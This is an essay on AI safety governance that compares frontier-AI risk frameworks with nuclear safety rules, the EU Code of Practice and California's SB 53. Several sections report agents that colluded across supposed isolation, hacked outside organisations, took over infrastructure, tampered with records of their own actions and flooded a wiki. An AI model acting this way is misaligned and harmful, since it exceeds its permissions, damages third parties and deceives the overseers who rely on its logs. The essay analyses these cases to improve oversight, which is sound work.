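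It is hard to tell how many of the August measures were a response to the break-in. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the break-in. At that threshold, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before release, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. This existing requirement may therefore explain much of what the company did in August, but not the July shutdowns, which came before the finding about Astra.

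OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, and has since released the model.

### A broader approach, but no new list

In August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was under way. No new version had appeared by early December, and the framework's tracked categories were still the three from 2025.

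In September, OpenAI separately published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how the company will investigate and disclose cases in which models act against its intentions. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release.

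These documents mostly extend protections to earlier stages of a model's development rather than adding hazards to the tracked list. That may be the more useful change, because securely containing a model during testing also helps against hazards nobody has thought of. But OpenAI's promises to hold back dangerous models are in the Preparedness Framework, which still has no threshold for unapproved cooperation between agents.

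### Refinement or expansion?

Whether unapproved cooperation between agents counts as a new hazard depends on which of OpenAI's two registers is used. The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI announced in May, already listed loss of control, so adding this hazard would refine an existing entry. The Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for loss of control, so adding it there would expand the tracked list. Two of that framework's research categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, are closely related but have no thresholds. An online critique from 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that only the cybersecurity category triggered safeguards against misalignment, so whether OpenAI had to apply them depended on the model's hacking ability.

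OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation, but people had thought about this general danger before July. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers had given METR access to their most capable internal models and information about how they monitored AI use.

To see how each reading changes the total risk, suppose the hypothetical developer's original register had listed loss of control, at 0.02, instead of runaway automated research. The staff now assign 0.01 to a severe incident caused by agents cooperating without approval. The last column still uses the refinement reading, but with a higher estimate for cyberattacks.

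| Cause of the first severe incident | Before | Refinement | Expansion | Refinement, cyberattack re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| Cyberattack | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.0594 | 0.08 |
| Loss of control, one agent | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.01 |
| Loss of control, cooperating agents | not considered | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| No severe incident | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.891 | 0.88 |
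| Total risk of a severe incident | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.109 | 0.12 |

As in the cases of the coin and the second tenant, the right reading depends on whether the old 0.02 covered loss of control by any route or only by one model acting alone. With these numbers the choice hardly matters, because both totals are below 0.11, the level at which the developer has to pause.

The effect on the old rows matters more. In July, agents combined their discoveries and achieved more than any could have alone, and OpenAI expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately. If the staff raise the cyberattack figure from 0.06 to 0.08 for this reason, the total reaches 0.12 and the developer has to pause, even if the loss of control row already covered cooperation.

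The estimates in other rows should rise too. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, so any estimate based on testing one agent at a time may be too low. The agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which makes the theft or leak of a model more likely than staff may have assumed. Some agents tampered with records of their own actions, so the estimate for undermining safeguards should rise. The estimate for loss of control should rise because something of the kind has now happened. The incident gives much less reason to revise the estimate for biological misuse by customers, because they use models with the safeguards switched on.

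The incident also makes it easier to write a threshold for this hazard. Collusion between agents was hard to fit under OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, but the company has now built a test for a closely related danger. The test measures how often a model attacks the systems around it during a hacking evaluation. That rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software.

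OpenAI also knows more about the cause. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A developer can therefore give agents impossible tasks in a secure setting and see whether they stop or look for a way out of it.

### Searching past records

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* confirms that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, nine days after the disclosure, Anthropic announced that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests. Anthropic halted all such tests on the day it found the suspicious transcripts, according to IT Brief New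 Zealand. OpenAI's staff had let their test continue on 27 June, but Anthropic already knew the outcome of OpenAI's test when it made its decision.

Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

The events at Anthropic had a different cause. Its models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model stopped its attack when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic found these cases by searching for test models that had reached outside systems, whatever the cause. It could have missed them if it had searched only for agents cooperating without approval.

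The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says the scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

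When a company adds a category, it should therefore search its past records for cases it missed. The search also helps it estimate the new category's probability, which reverse Bayesianism does not specify. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, which is a better starting point than a guess. That rate may not hold, because all three incidents happened in tests from the same outside partner, and correcting the setup should prevent most repeats.

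A search can miss cases too. If Anthropic's scan detects four in every five cases, finding four suggests it missed about one. A scan that starts by looking for signs of internet access will also tend to miss agents that misbehave without leaving the test environment.

When OpenAI reviewed millions of its own past runs, it found that severe forms of unapproved communication, such as sharing data, had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company already had the evidence but recognised the trend only after it knew what to look for.

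In September, outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported another episode, in which OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had kept the episode from the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Within two weeks, OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months.

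Companies have reasons not to search their records for incidents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and the European Commission has reportedly questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that never searches has less to explain, and a rule requiring every developer to search its records after a new kind of incident would remove some of that advantage.

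### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders working inside a company might notice something that its own staff have misclassified. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI named four outside groups, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

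METR's assignment is the closest to a search for unfamiliar hazards. OpenAI asks METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed (terms quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). METR can set its own priorities within that run.

The other groups have more specific tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

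Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the group may not publish results about internal-only models. An internal-only model drove the July break-in, so this limit could have kept much of what happened private. Transluce could still report such results to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full text.

Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an Apollo researcher had heard in June about the internal team's sighting in late May, Apollo would have needed either records to support the story or OpenAI's confirmation to publish it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could publicly report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

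Critics say the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers share this view. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but he welcomes the programme because the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

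Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Waiting is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a long delay can be dangerous for a new kind of hazard, because other companies may not search their own records until they know what to look for. Assessors could avoid much of this conflict by publishing a general description of the hazard immediately and the technical details after the fix.

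## The nuclear rule for accidents of a type not analysed before

When an assessor spots a new hazard, the company still has to decide whether to stop work while somebody investigates. Two US nuclear regulators have rules for much the same decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors, and its rule covers operators who want to change something. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear research and weapons facilities, and its rule also covers contractors who discover that their safety analysis may have been wrong.

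### Changing a reactor

A reactor's operator keeps a safety analysis report that describes the plant and evaluates possible accidents. Under the NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant or its procedures, or run a test the report doesn't describe, without the NRC's prior approval. It needs approval if doing so would alter the technical specifications in its licence or meet any of the eight criteria listed in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*.

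Four of the criteria concern accidents and malfunctions already evaluated in the report. The operator must apply for a licence amendment if the change would increase the likelihood or harm of any of them more than minimally. The fifth criterion covers accidents missing from the report and requires an amendment if the change would create "a possibility for an accident of a different type than any previously evaluated".

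That criterion applies to any possible accident of a new type, however unlikely. An operator can compare the new frequency of a known accident with the old one, but an accident nobody has analysed has no old frequency, so the rule doesn't require an estimate of how likely it is. This avoids the question, left open by reverse Bayesianism, of how much probability the hypothetical developer should give a new row.

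The rule still leaves room for dispute about what the old headings covered. Suppose an operator wants to replace the separate controls on two cooling pumps with one computer, and its report has analysed the failure of either pump but not of both at once. Whether a double failure is a new type of accident or a worse case of an old one depends on how broadly the report defined "pump failure". Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Draft Revision to Its Endorsement of Industry Guidance* (2016) records that, after a review in 2015, the NRC wanted to clarify the industry's guidance on this criterion, among others. The rule dates from 1962, so the matter was still unsettled after half a century of use.

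The NRC partly relaxed this rule for equipment malfunctions. The older wording, which the Federal Register (1999) reproduces, required approval for any possible malfunction "of a different type". NRC (1999) describes a staff proposal to let operators go ahead if the malfunction was new but they had already evaluated its result, and the current sixth criterion requires approval only for a possible malfunction with a "different result". If a plant can already cope with a failed pump, a new cause of pump failure makes little difference. An AI developer could treat a new route to a familiar harm in the same way, provided its safeguards work regardless of the route.

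In 2026 the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed two more changes to the rule. They would let operators use numerical risk results to show that any increase in the likelihood of a known accident or malfunction was minimal, and change some methods of analysis without review. Neither change affects the test for new types of accident, which is sensible, since nobody can calculate the frequency of an accident they have not modelled. The changes were still a proposal in late October, when the NRC finalised a different rule, its first major reactor rule under the president's 2025 order to speed up licensing (gHale 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*).

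An operator that decides it needs no amendment must write down why and keep the explanation. OpenAI had no such duty when it added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training in April 2025. If someone had been required to explain in writing why the change could not create a new kind of harm, they might have remembered the company's rule against sycophancy.

### Finding a gap in the analysis

DOE's rule, 10 CFR 830.203, still uses a term that the NRC has dropped, the "unreviewed safety question". DOE's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020) defines this as any of three situations:

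- A known accident or malfunction could become more likely or more harmful.
- A change or discovery could create the "possibility of an accident or malfunction of a different type than any evaluated previously".
- The safety analysis "may not be bounding or may be otherwise inadequate", where "bounding" means that the worst case analysed is at least as bad as anything that could happen.

The third situation can arise without a change to the plant or a named accident. It is a catch-all, like OpenAI's old row for unknown unknowns, but it is more usable because staff can check a document for gaps more easily than they can rate the danger of unknown hazards.

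A contractor that "discovers or is made aware of" a potential inadequacy must put the facility in a safe condition or keep it in one, notify DOE, determine whether the problem is an unreviewed safety question, and submit an evaluation before lifting any restrictions. The contractor has to act before it knows whether the problem is real, and a warning from an outsider counts as much as its own discovery. Elsewhere in the regulations, DOE lets contractors adjust their effort to the size of the hazard, but it forbids this for unreviewed safety questions.

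The determination also settles who decides what happens next, which DOE's guide to the rule calls a significant element of the process. The contractor remains in charge unless the problem is an unreviewed safety question, in which case it needs DOE's approval for any action that involves the problem. The contractor can ask DOE to approve a temporary change to the facility's safety rules, so work need not wait for the whole analysis to be rewritten.

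In 2020, DOE removed a reduced "margin of safety" from its criteria for an unreviewed safety question. Some commenters wanted DOE to replace it with more specific tests, as the NRC had done for large reactors. DOE replied that the criterion was vague, had never caught a problem that the others missed, and distracted from real ones. Those are good reasons to shorten a list, and a company that drops a hazard category could be asked for the same evidence.

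### OpenAI's warnings under the DOE rule

DOE's rule doesn't apply to AI, but OpenAI's account of its July break-ins is detailed enough to show what the rule would have required. The table shows those requirements as if the rule had applied on 27 June, when responders learned of the agents' message board.

| Duty | What it would have required | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Make the facility safe | Stop the hacking test or cut the agents off from one another | Let the test continue |
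| Notify the regulator | Report the message board | Told Hugging Face and the public after 19 July |
| Determine whether the question is unreviewed | Ask whether cooperating agents could cause harm that nobody had analysed | Treated the signs of 5 July as a flaw in its software |
| Submit an evaluation before lifting restrictions | Explain the agents' behaviour before any restart | Repaired the known weaknesses and restarted on 7 July |

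The agents were supposed to be isolated. If OpenAI had written that down as an assumption of its safety analysis, the message board would have shown that the analysis was wrong. The on-call staff would have had to stop for that reason, without needing to judge how dangerous the agents were.

The rule might still have failed. It requires a contractor to submit an evaluation, but DOE has to approve the next step only if the contractor finds an unreviewed safety question. Responders who saw only a software flaw could have reported that they had fixed it, then restarted the test. The rule would at least have made them tell somebody outside the team, in writing, whether a new type of accident was possible.

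A pause of fixed length, such as Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before using new models for research, would not have been enough either. A 14-day pause from 27 June would have ended on 11 July, the day the break-in at Hugging Face began. If OpenAI had then resumed without learning anything, the pause would probably only have postponed the break-in. DOE's restrictions instead last until the contractor has submitted an evaluation.

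### What a hold has to be worth

Suppose the hypothetical developer discovers a new hazard and needs 14 days to evaluate it. Suspending the work costs $10 million a day, or $140 million in all. If the hazard is real and the developer carries on, it could cause a loss of $20 billion, which the hold would avert. The hold is worth its cost if

chance of the loss × $20 billion > $140 million,

which means a chance above 140/20,000, or 0.7%.

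A developer that always stopped at exactly this level would avert a loss about once in 143 holds. Each of the other 142 would look like a waste of $140 million, and managers would come under pressure to stop less often. This is a reason to judge a hold by what staff knew when they ordered it.

The threshold depends heavily on the details. If the staff could finish the evaluation in four days, the hold would cost $40 million and the threshold would fall to 0.2%, so a company that investigates quickly can justify stopping more readily. If the hold had only an even chance of averting the loss, the threshold would double from 0.7% to 1.4%. A developer that expected to pay only $2 billion of the damage, with other people bearing the rest, would not want to stop below 7%. The gap between 0.7% and 7% is the main argument for having someone other than the developer decide.

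If the developer can investigate just as well while work continues, the hold averts only a loss that would have happened during its 14 days. A hazard with a 10% chance of causing the loss over a year has only about a 0.4% chance of causing it in any one fortnight, if the risk is the same every day, so the hold would not be worthwhile. But if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, it can't take them back after the investigation, so the whole 10% counts and waiting is clearly right.

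### When the chance is only a range

Staff who have just learned of a hazard can rarely say whether its probability is above or below 0.7%. If they can say only that it is between 0.1% and 3%, the expected loss from carrying on is between $20 million and $600 million, a range that includes the cost of the hold.

| Way of deciding | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the highest chance | 3% × $20 billion = $600 million | Hold |
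| Take the ordinary midpoint | 1.55% × $20 billion = $310 million | Hold |
| Take the midpoint by ratio | 0.55% × $20 billion = $110 million | Continue |
| Assume the lowest chance | 0.1% × $20 billion = $20 million | Continue |
| Minimise the largest regret | Holding is at most $120 million worse than continuing; continuing is at most $460 million worse than holding | Hold |

The two midpoints differ because 0.55% is the midpoint by ratio, as many times larger than 0.1% as it is smaller than 3%, while 1.55% is the same distance from each. People who are unsure of the order of magnitude have some reason to prefer the midpoint by ratio, so even taking a midpoint doesn't settle the question. Another method is to weight each end of the range. The developer should then hold if it gives the upper end a weight of more than about 0.21.

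Every method would favour a hold if the range were 1% to 3%, and none would if it were 0.1% to 0.5%. The first day can therefore be better spent finding out whether the range includes 0.7% than arguing about how to treat the range. A developer that always assumed the highest chance would stop for almost everything, because hardly anyone can rule out a 0.7% chance for a hazard they have only just thought of.

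### Precaution when surprises tend to be bad

These calculations leave out hazards that nobody has thought of. Economists usually defend precaution by arguing that waiting brings information and that risk analyses tend to omit its value. Grant and Quiggin (2012), in *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, defend it on the grounds that no analysis can include every relevant possibility.

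A decision-maker may have to choose between an option whose consequences she understands well and one that depends largely on things she hasn't considered. Past surprises give her reason to expect more. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis based only on known risks makes the poorly understood option look better than it is. A precautionary rule corrects this bias by removing some options before she compares the expected results of the rest.

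She can't prove from her own list of possibilities that such a rule will help, because by that list, ruling out options can never improve her expected result and may worsen it. Only an outsider who knew all the possibilities could calculate the benefit. Grant and Quiggin therefore call the rule "ecologically rational", meaning that it suits the environment in which it is used. She has to judge from experience whether her environment is of that kind.

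They offered two versions and later gave axioms for both in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*. The strong version excludes any plan open to unfavourable surprises. The modified version allows such a plan if a fallback would keep the loss below the gain expected without a surprise. Quiggin (2013) explains in *Carbon Pricing and the Precautionary Principle* that the modified version does better than the strong one if an unfavourable surprise is less than 50% likely.

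Suppose releasing a model is worth 100 if nothing unexpected happens, and withdrawing it after a bad surprise would limit the loss to 60. Even if the chance of a bad surprise were one half, the expected value would be 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, so releasing it would still be better than not releasing it. If the model could not be withdrawn, the loss might be 2,000, and releasing it would be a mistake if the chance of a bad surprise exceeded about 5%.

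On this view, a developer may host a model it doesn't fully understand if it can withdraw the model quickly, but it needs far more confidence before it publishes the weights. DOE's rule resembles the modified form. It lets a facility operate even though its safety analysis might have gaps, because the contractor must put the facility in a safe condition as soon as anyone finds one.

### Surprises on the side of caution

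The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Grant and Quiggin quote, objects that the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Stopping can also cause unexpected harm. Shutting down a reactor in a cold spell may leave people without heating, and a developer that pauses may lose its lead to a less careful rival, as Anthropic argued when it withdrew its unilateral promises.

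Quiggin replies that people should ask where surprises are likely. The cautious option is the one least exposed to them, even if it requires more change than the alternatives. In climate policy, he estimates that cutting emissions by 90% over 40 years would cost about 3% of national income, roughly a year's growth, and argues that errors in his assumptions would not change this estimate much. Nobody understands the effects of unchecked emissions nearly as well. Precaution therefore favours cutting emissions, despite the large changes required. If the climate turned out to be less sensitive than expected, the unburned fuel would still be available.

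The reply works well for a 14-day hold. Most of the cost is lost revenue and staff time, which the developer can estimate, and the developer still has the model afterwards. It works less well for a pause of several years, because nobody can predict with much confidence what rivals, governments and customers would do in that time. DOE's wording helps limit such surprises. The rule requires a "safe condition", not necessarily a shutdown, so the contractor can choose restrictions that don't create dangers of their own.

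The argument also depends on most surprises being bad. That is easy to accept for a working reactor, which already does what its designers wanted, but a research laboratory trains new models partly in the hope of good surprises, such as abilities nobody planned. Grant and Quiggin's argument therefore seems stronger for a gap in the safety analysis of a running test than for AI research in general.

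### What AI developers could borrow

In AI, the nearest equivalent of a reactor's safety analysis is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares this tradition with the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed since 2024.

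Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but much less of the method. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most AI safety cases concentrate on whether to deploy a finished model, and conclude that it is safe because tests found no dangerous ability or behaviour. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its designers made throughout development, not because aircraft don't crash in tests. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made.

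This difference affects whether a rule like DOE's could work. A finding that a model failed a set of hacking tests contains few assumptions that a later discovery could contradict. An argument that the model is safe because, for instance, its agents can't communicate or reach the internet gives staff assumptions to check. OpenAI's September proposal for safety cases during training would move the argument to an earlier stage. If it had been in place in July, it might have covered the tests that went wrong that month.

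Nuclear operators also have a far more complete hazard analysis than AI developers. DOE requires contractors to systematically identify natural and man-made hazards, and it defines a hazard regardless of how likely an accident is, so a contractor can't leave one out because it seems improbable. Most frontier safety frameworks cover so few categories that many harms would be "of a different type". A developer that copied the NRC's test would either stop constantly or interpret its own categories so broadly that it never stopped.

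A reactor operator that wants to make a change of this kind must persuade a separate body, the NRC. DOE's arrangement is closer to an AI company's, because the law makes the Energy Secretary both "operator and regulator" of defence nuclear facilities (Sosson 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Private contractors run many of the sites, so DOE checks somebody else's work, but it also wants that work done. The Safety Board can examine the facilities and make recommendations, but DOE makes the decisions. In July the Board told Congress that DOE had refused eight of its requests for access, including some for information the Board had long received (DNFSB 2026). AI companies' embedded assessors also depend on the company for access, so they could have the same problem.

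Reactors change slowly, too. An operator can examine one modification at a time, and only has to send the NRC a summary of its changes every 24 months. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period, and each round of training can alter the model's behaviour in ways that nobody specified. A developer also has to know what it is running before it can make anything safe, and OpenAI's incomplete shutdown in July suggests that OpenAI didn't.

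A developer could still adopt DOE's four duties without a complete catalogue of accidents. It could list the assumptions that make each test or release acceptable, for example that agents are isolated, monitors record everything the agents do, and staff can withdraw the model within an hour. If evidence emerged against any of these assumptions, the developer would stop the work until somebody outside the team had received a written evaluation. The list would be much shorter than a list of everything that might go wrong, and staff could check it without estimating a probability.

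## Closed and open lists in law: the European Code of Practice and California's SB 53

AI developers rarely have a written safety analysis like a nuclear facility's, so a law on advanced AI has to specify in some other way which hazards a company must deal with. It can use a closed list, which names the hazards and gives the company no duties about any others, or it can add an open duty to look for hazards that the law doesn't name. California chose a closed list for Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which it enacted in September 2025. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks) combines a short list with an open duty.

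### Four named risks and a search for others

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are broadly risks of large-scale harm. The Code describes one way to do this. It is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces the Code's caveat that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta has not, according to Tech Policy Press.

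The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risks, names four that every signatory must assess:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

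For each named risk, a signatory has to set measurable tiers, which work like capability thresholds and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. It therefore can't leave out a named risk on the grounds that the tests for it are immature. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines no levels for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this requirement. But the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives unredacted frameworks and may have seen levels that the public hasn't.

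The company also has to search for other systemic risks by listing candidates under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, economic security and the concentration of power. The company has to consider three kinds of information when it compiles the list.

| Information | Examples |
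|---|---|
| Research not tied to one model | Published studies, incident databases, forecasts, interviews with experts or the public |
| Evidence about its own models and similar ones | Monitoring after release, serious incidents, near misses |
| Official communications | Information from the AI Office, its Scientific Panel of independent experts, or groups the Office has endorsed |

The company then examines what could cause each candidate risk and decides which risks are systemic. To help, the Code provides a long, expressly incomplete list of causes, including models "colluding" with other models. If the hypothetical developer's staff had followed the Code, they would have come across collusion before the researcher raised it.

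If tiers don't suit a risk that a company has identified itself, the company can use other criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. This avoids the difficulty with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tracks a hazard only if staff can measure it. The company must also judge whether the model's overall risk is acceptable, so a new hazard can change the decision about a model even if the hazard is tolerable on its own.

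This comes close to the search for unknown risks that Stelling and colleagues found almost no company had promised. However, the Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour only as a way of studying a risk that the company has already identified. If testers looking into cyberattacks notice something unrelated, it still counts as information about the model for the next search, but no measure requires a test with no particular risk in mind.

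A signatory has to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate. Those grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving similar models, so an incident at one company can oblige another to reassess its framework. Whenever a company changes its framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

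### Fifty casualties or a billion dollars, by three routes

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

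- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades the control of its developer or user

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve both a large enough harm and one of three listed routes to it, though the summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these as alternatives. Helping someone make a weapon that could injure only ten people therefore does not qualify, and neither does killing a thousand people by an unlisted route.

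SB 53 excludes some harms however they are caused. It doesn't count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property, so AI agents that crashed a stock market might cause no loss that the law recognises. Its single-incident requirement would also usually exclude emotional dependence on a chatbot, but the EU's Code lists public mental health among its examples of risks.

SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable". Lawyers normally use the word for what a reasonable person in the company's position would have anticipated, so not knowing about a hazard is no excuse if it was in the published literature. The bill that became New York's RAISE Act was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. But SB 53 covers a foreseeable harm only if it arises by a route on the law's list.

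The duty to report incidents is narrow as well. A developer has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control that causes death or injury
- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that causes death or injury
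- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it

If nobody is hurt, SB 53 may not require a company to report that its agent broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. Under the EU's Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

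SB 53's protection for whistleblowers depends partly on the same definition. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". An employee who discovered another kind of danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

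### Testing both laws on a blackout

Suppose thousands of companies that store electricity in batteries use the same AI model to decide when to charge them. An employee at each company approves the model's advice. One hot evening, the model gives every company the same advice, the batteries start charging in the same minute, and the surge in demand brings down the grid. The blackout kills 80 people. A month earlier, an engineer at the model's developer had noticed a smaller, harmless surge.

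The blackout isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, and it wouldn't have been one even if the engineer had predicted it exactly. The number of deaths is well above California's threshold, but nobody built a weapon, the model committed no crime, and it did what its users wanted.

In Europe, the hazard isn't one of the four named risks, but it fits the Code's examples of other risks, which include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. The developer might still object that the risk isn't systemic, because the Code requires a systemic risk to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and simple software that gave everyone the same advice could cause the same surge. The AI Office could answer that companies trust this model with the decision because it forecasts better than older software. The Code requires signatories to resolve doubts in good faith by considering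 how likely and severe the harm is. That rule favours the Office, but the developer makes the first judgement.

The table compares the duties under the Code with those under SB 53 for a hazard that fits one of California's three routes. None of the duties in the last column would apply to the blackout.

| Step | European Code | SB 53, for a listed route |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer searches before each release and monitors the model afterwards | The developer assesses the risk before each release and during internal use |
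| Report a near miss | The developer updates its report on the model in a "reasonable" time, then has five business days to share it | No duty, unless the model deceived its developer |
| Report deaths | The developer has 10 days from learning of its model's involvement, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupted infrastructure | The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
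| Assess again | The developer repeats the full assessment, with no fixed limit unless it is about to release a changed model | The developer follows its own framework and normally summarises risks from internal use every three months |
| Act | The developer restricts or withdraws the model if the risk is unacceptable, with no fixed limit | The developer follows its own framework |
| Revise the framework | The developer reassesses it within 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds | The developer reviews it yearly and publishes any material change, with reasons, within 30 days |

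The Code would help most after the small surge, when the developer could still prevent the deaths. The near miss is a reason to update the report and repeat the assessment, but the only deadline is a "reasonable" time, and a month might pass before anyone finished. The Code also requires an update every six months for a company's most capable models, but it exempts models that haven't changed, and here only the number of customers has grown.

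The Code doesn't make clear whether the developer can keep the model in service during the new assessment. A signatory may continue only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Its pre-release determination might stand until a new one replaces it, or the near miss might already have undermined it. DOE's rule settles this by requiring a contractor to make the facility safe before investigating.

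After the blackout, the 10 days for reporting deaths would start only when the developer learned that its model was involved. Investigators would probably begin with the grid and the batteries, so the developer could take months to find out. The Code anticipates part of this problem. It warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is often scattered or lost by the time a company learns of it, and it asks companies to keep records in advance.

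In California, a member of the public can also report a critical safety incident, and the Office of Emergency Services may review the report. The grid's operator could write to the Office about the blackout, but the law sets out no action for the Office to take if an incident doesn't meet the definition.

### How regulators can change the lists

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update some of SB 53's definitions. It reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review "catastrophic risk" or the three routes, which are the parts a new hazard would make out of date. Its recommendations go to the state legislature, which has to pass a bill to change anything.

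SB 53 took almost nine months to become law, from 7 January to 29 September 2025. If somebody discovered a new route to disaster in March 2027 and a legislator introduced a bill the following January, a bill that moved at the same speed would become law in late September 2028, about 18 months after the discovery. Legislators can move faster if they agree that there is an emergency.

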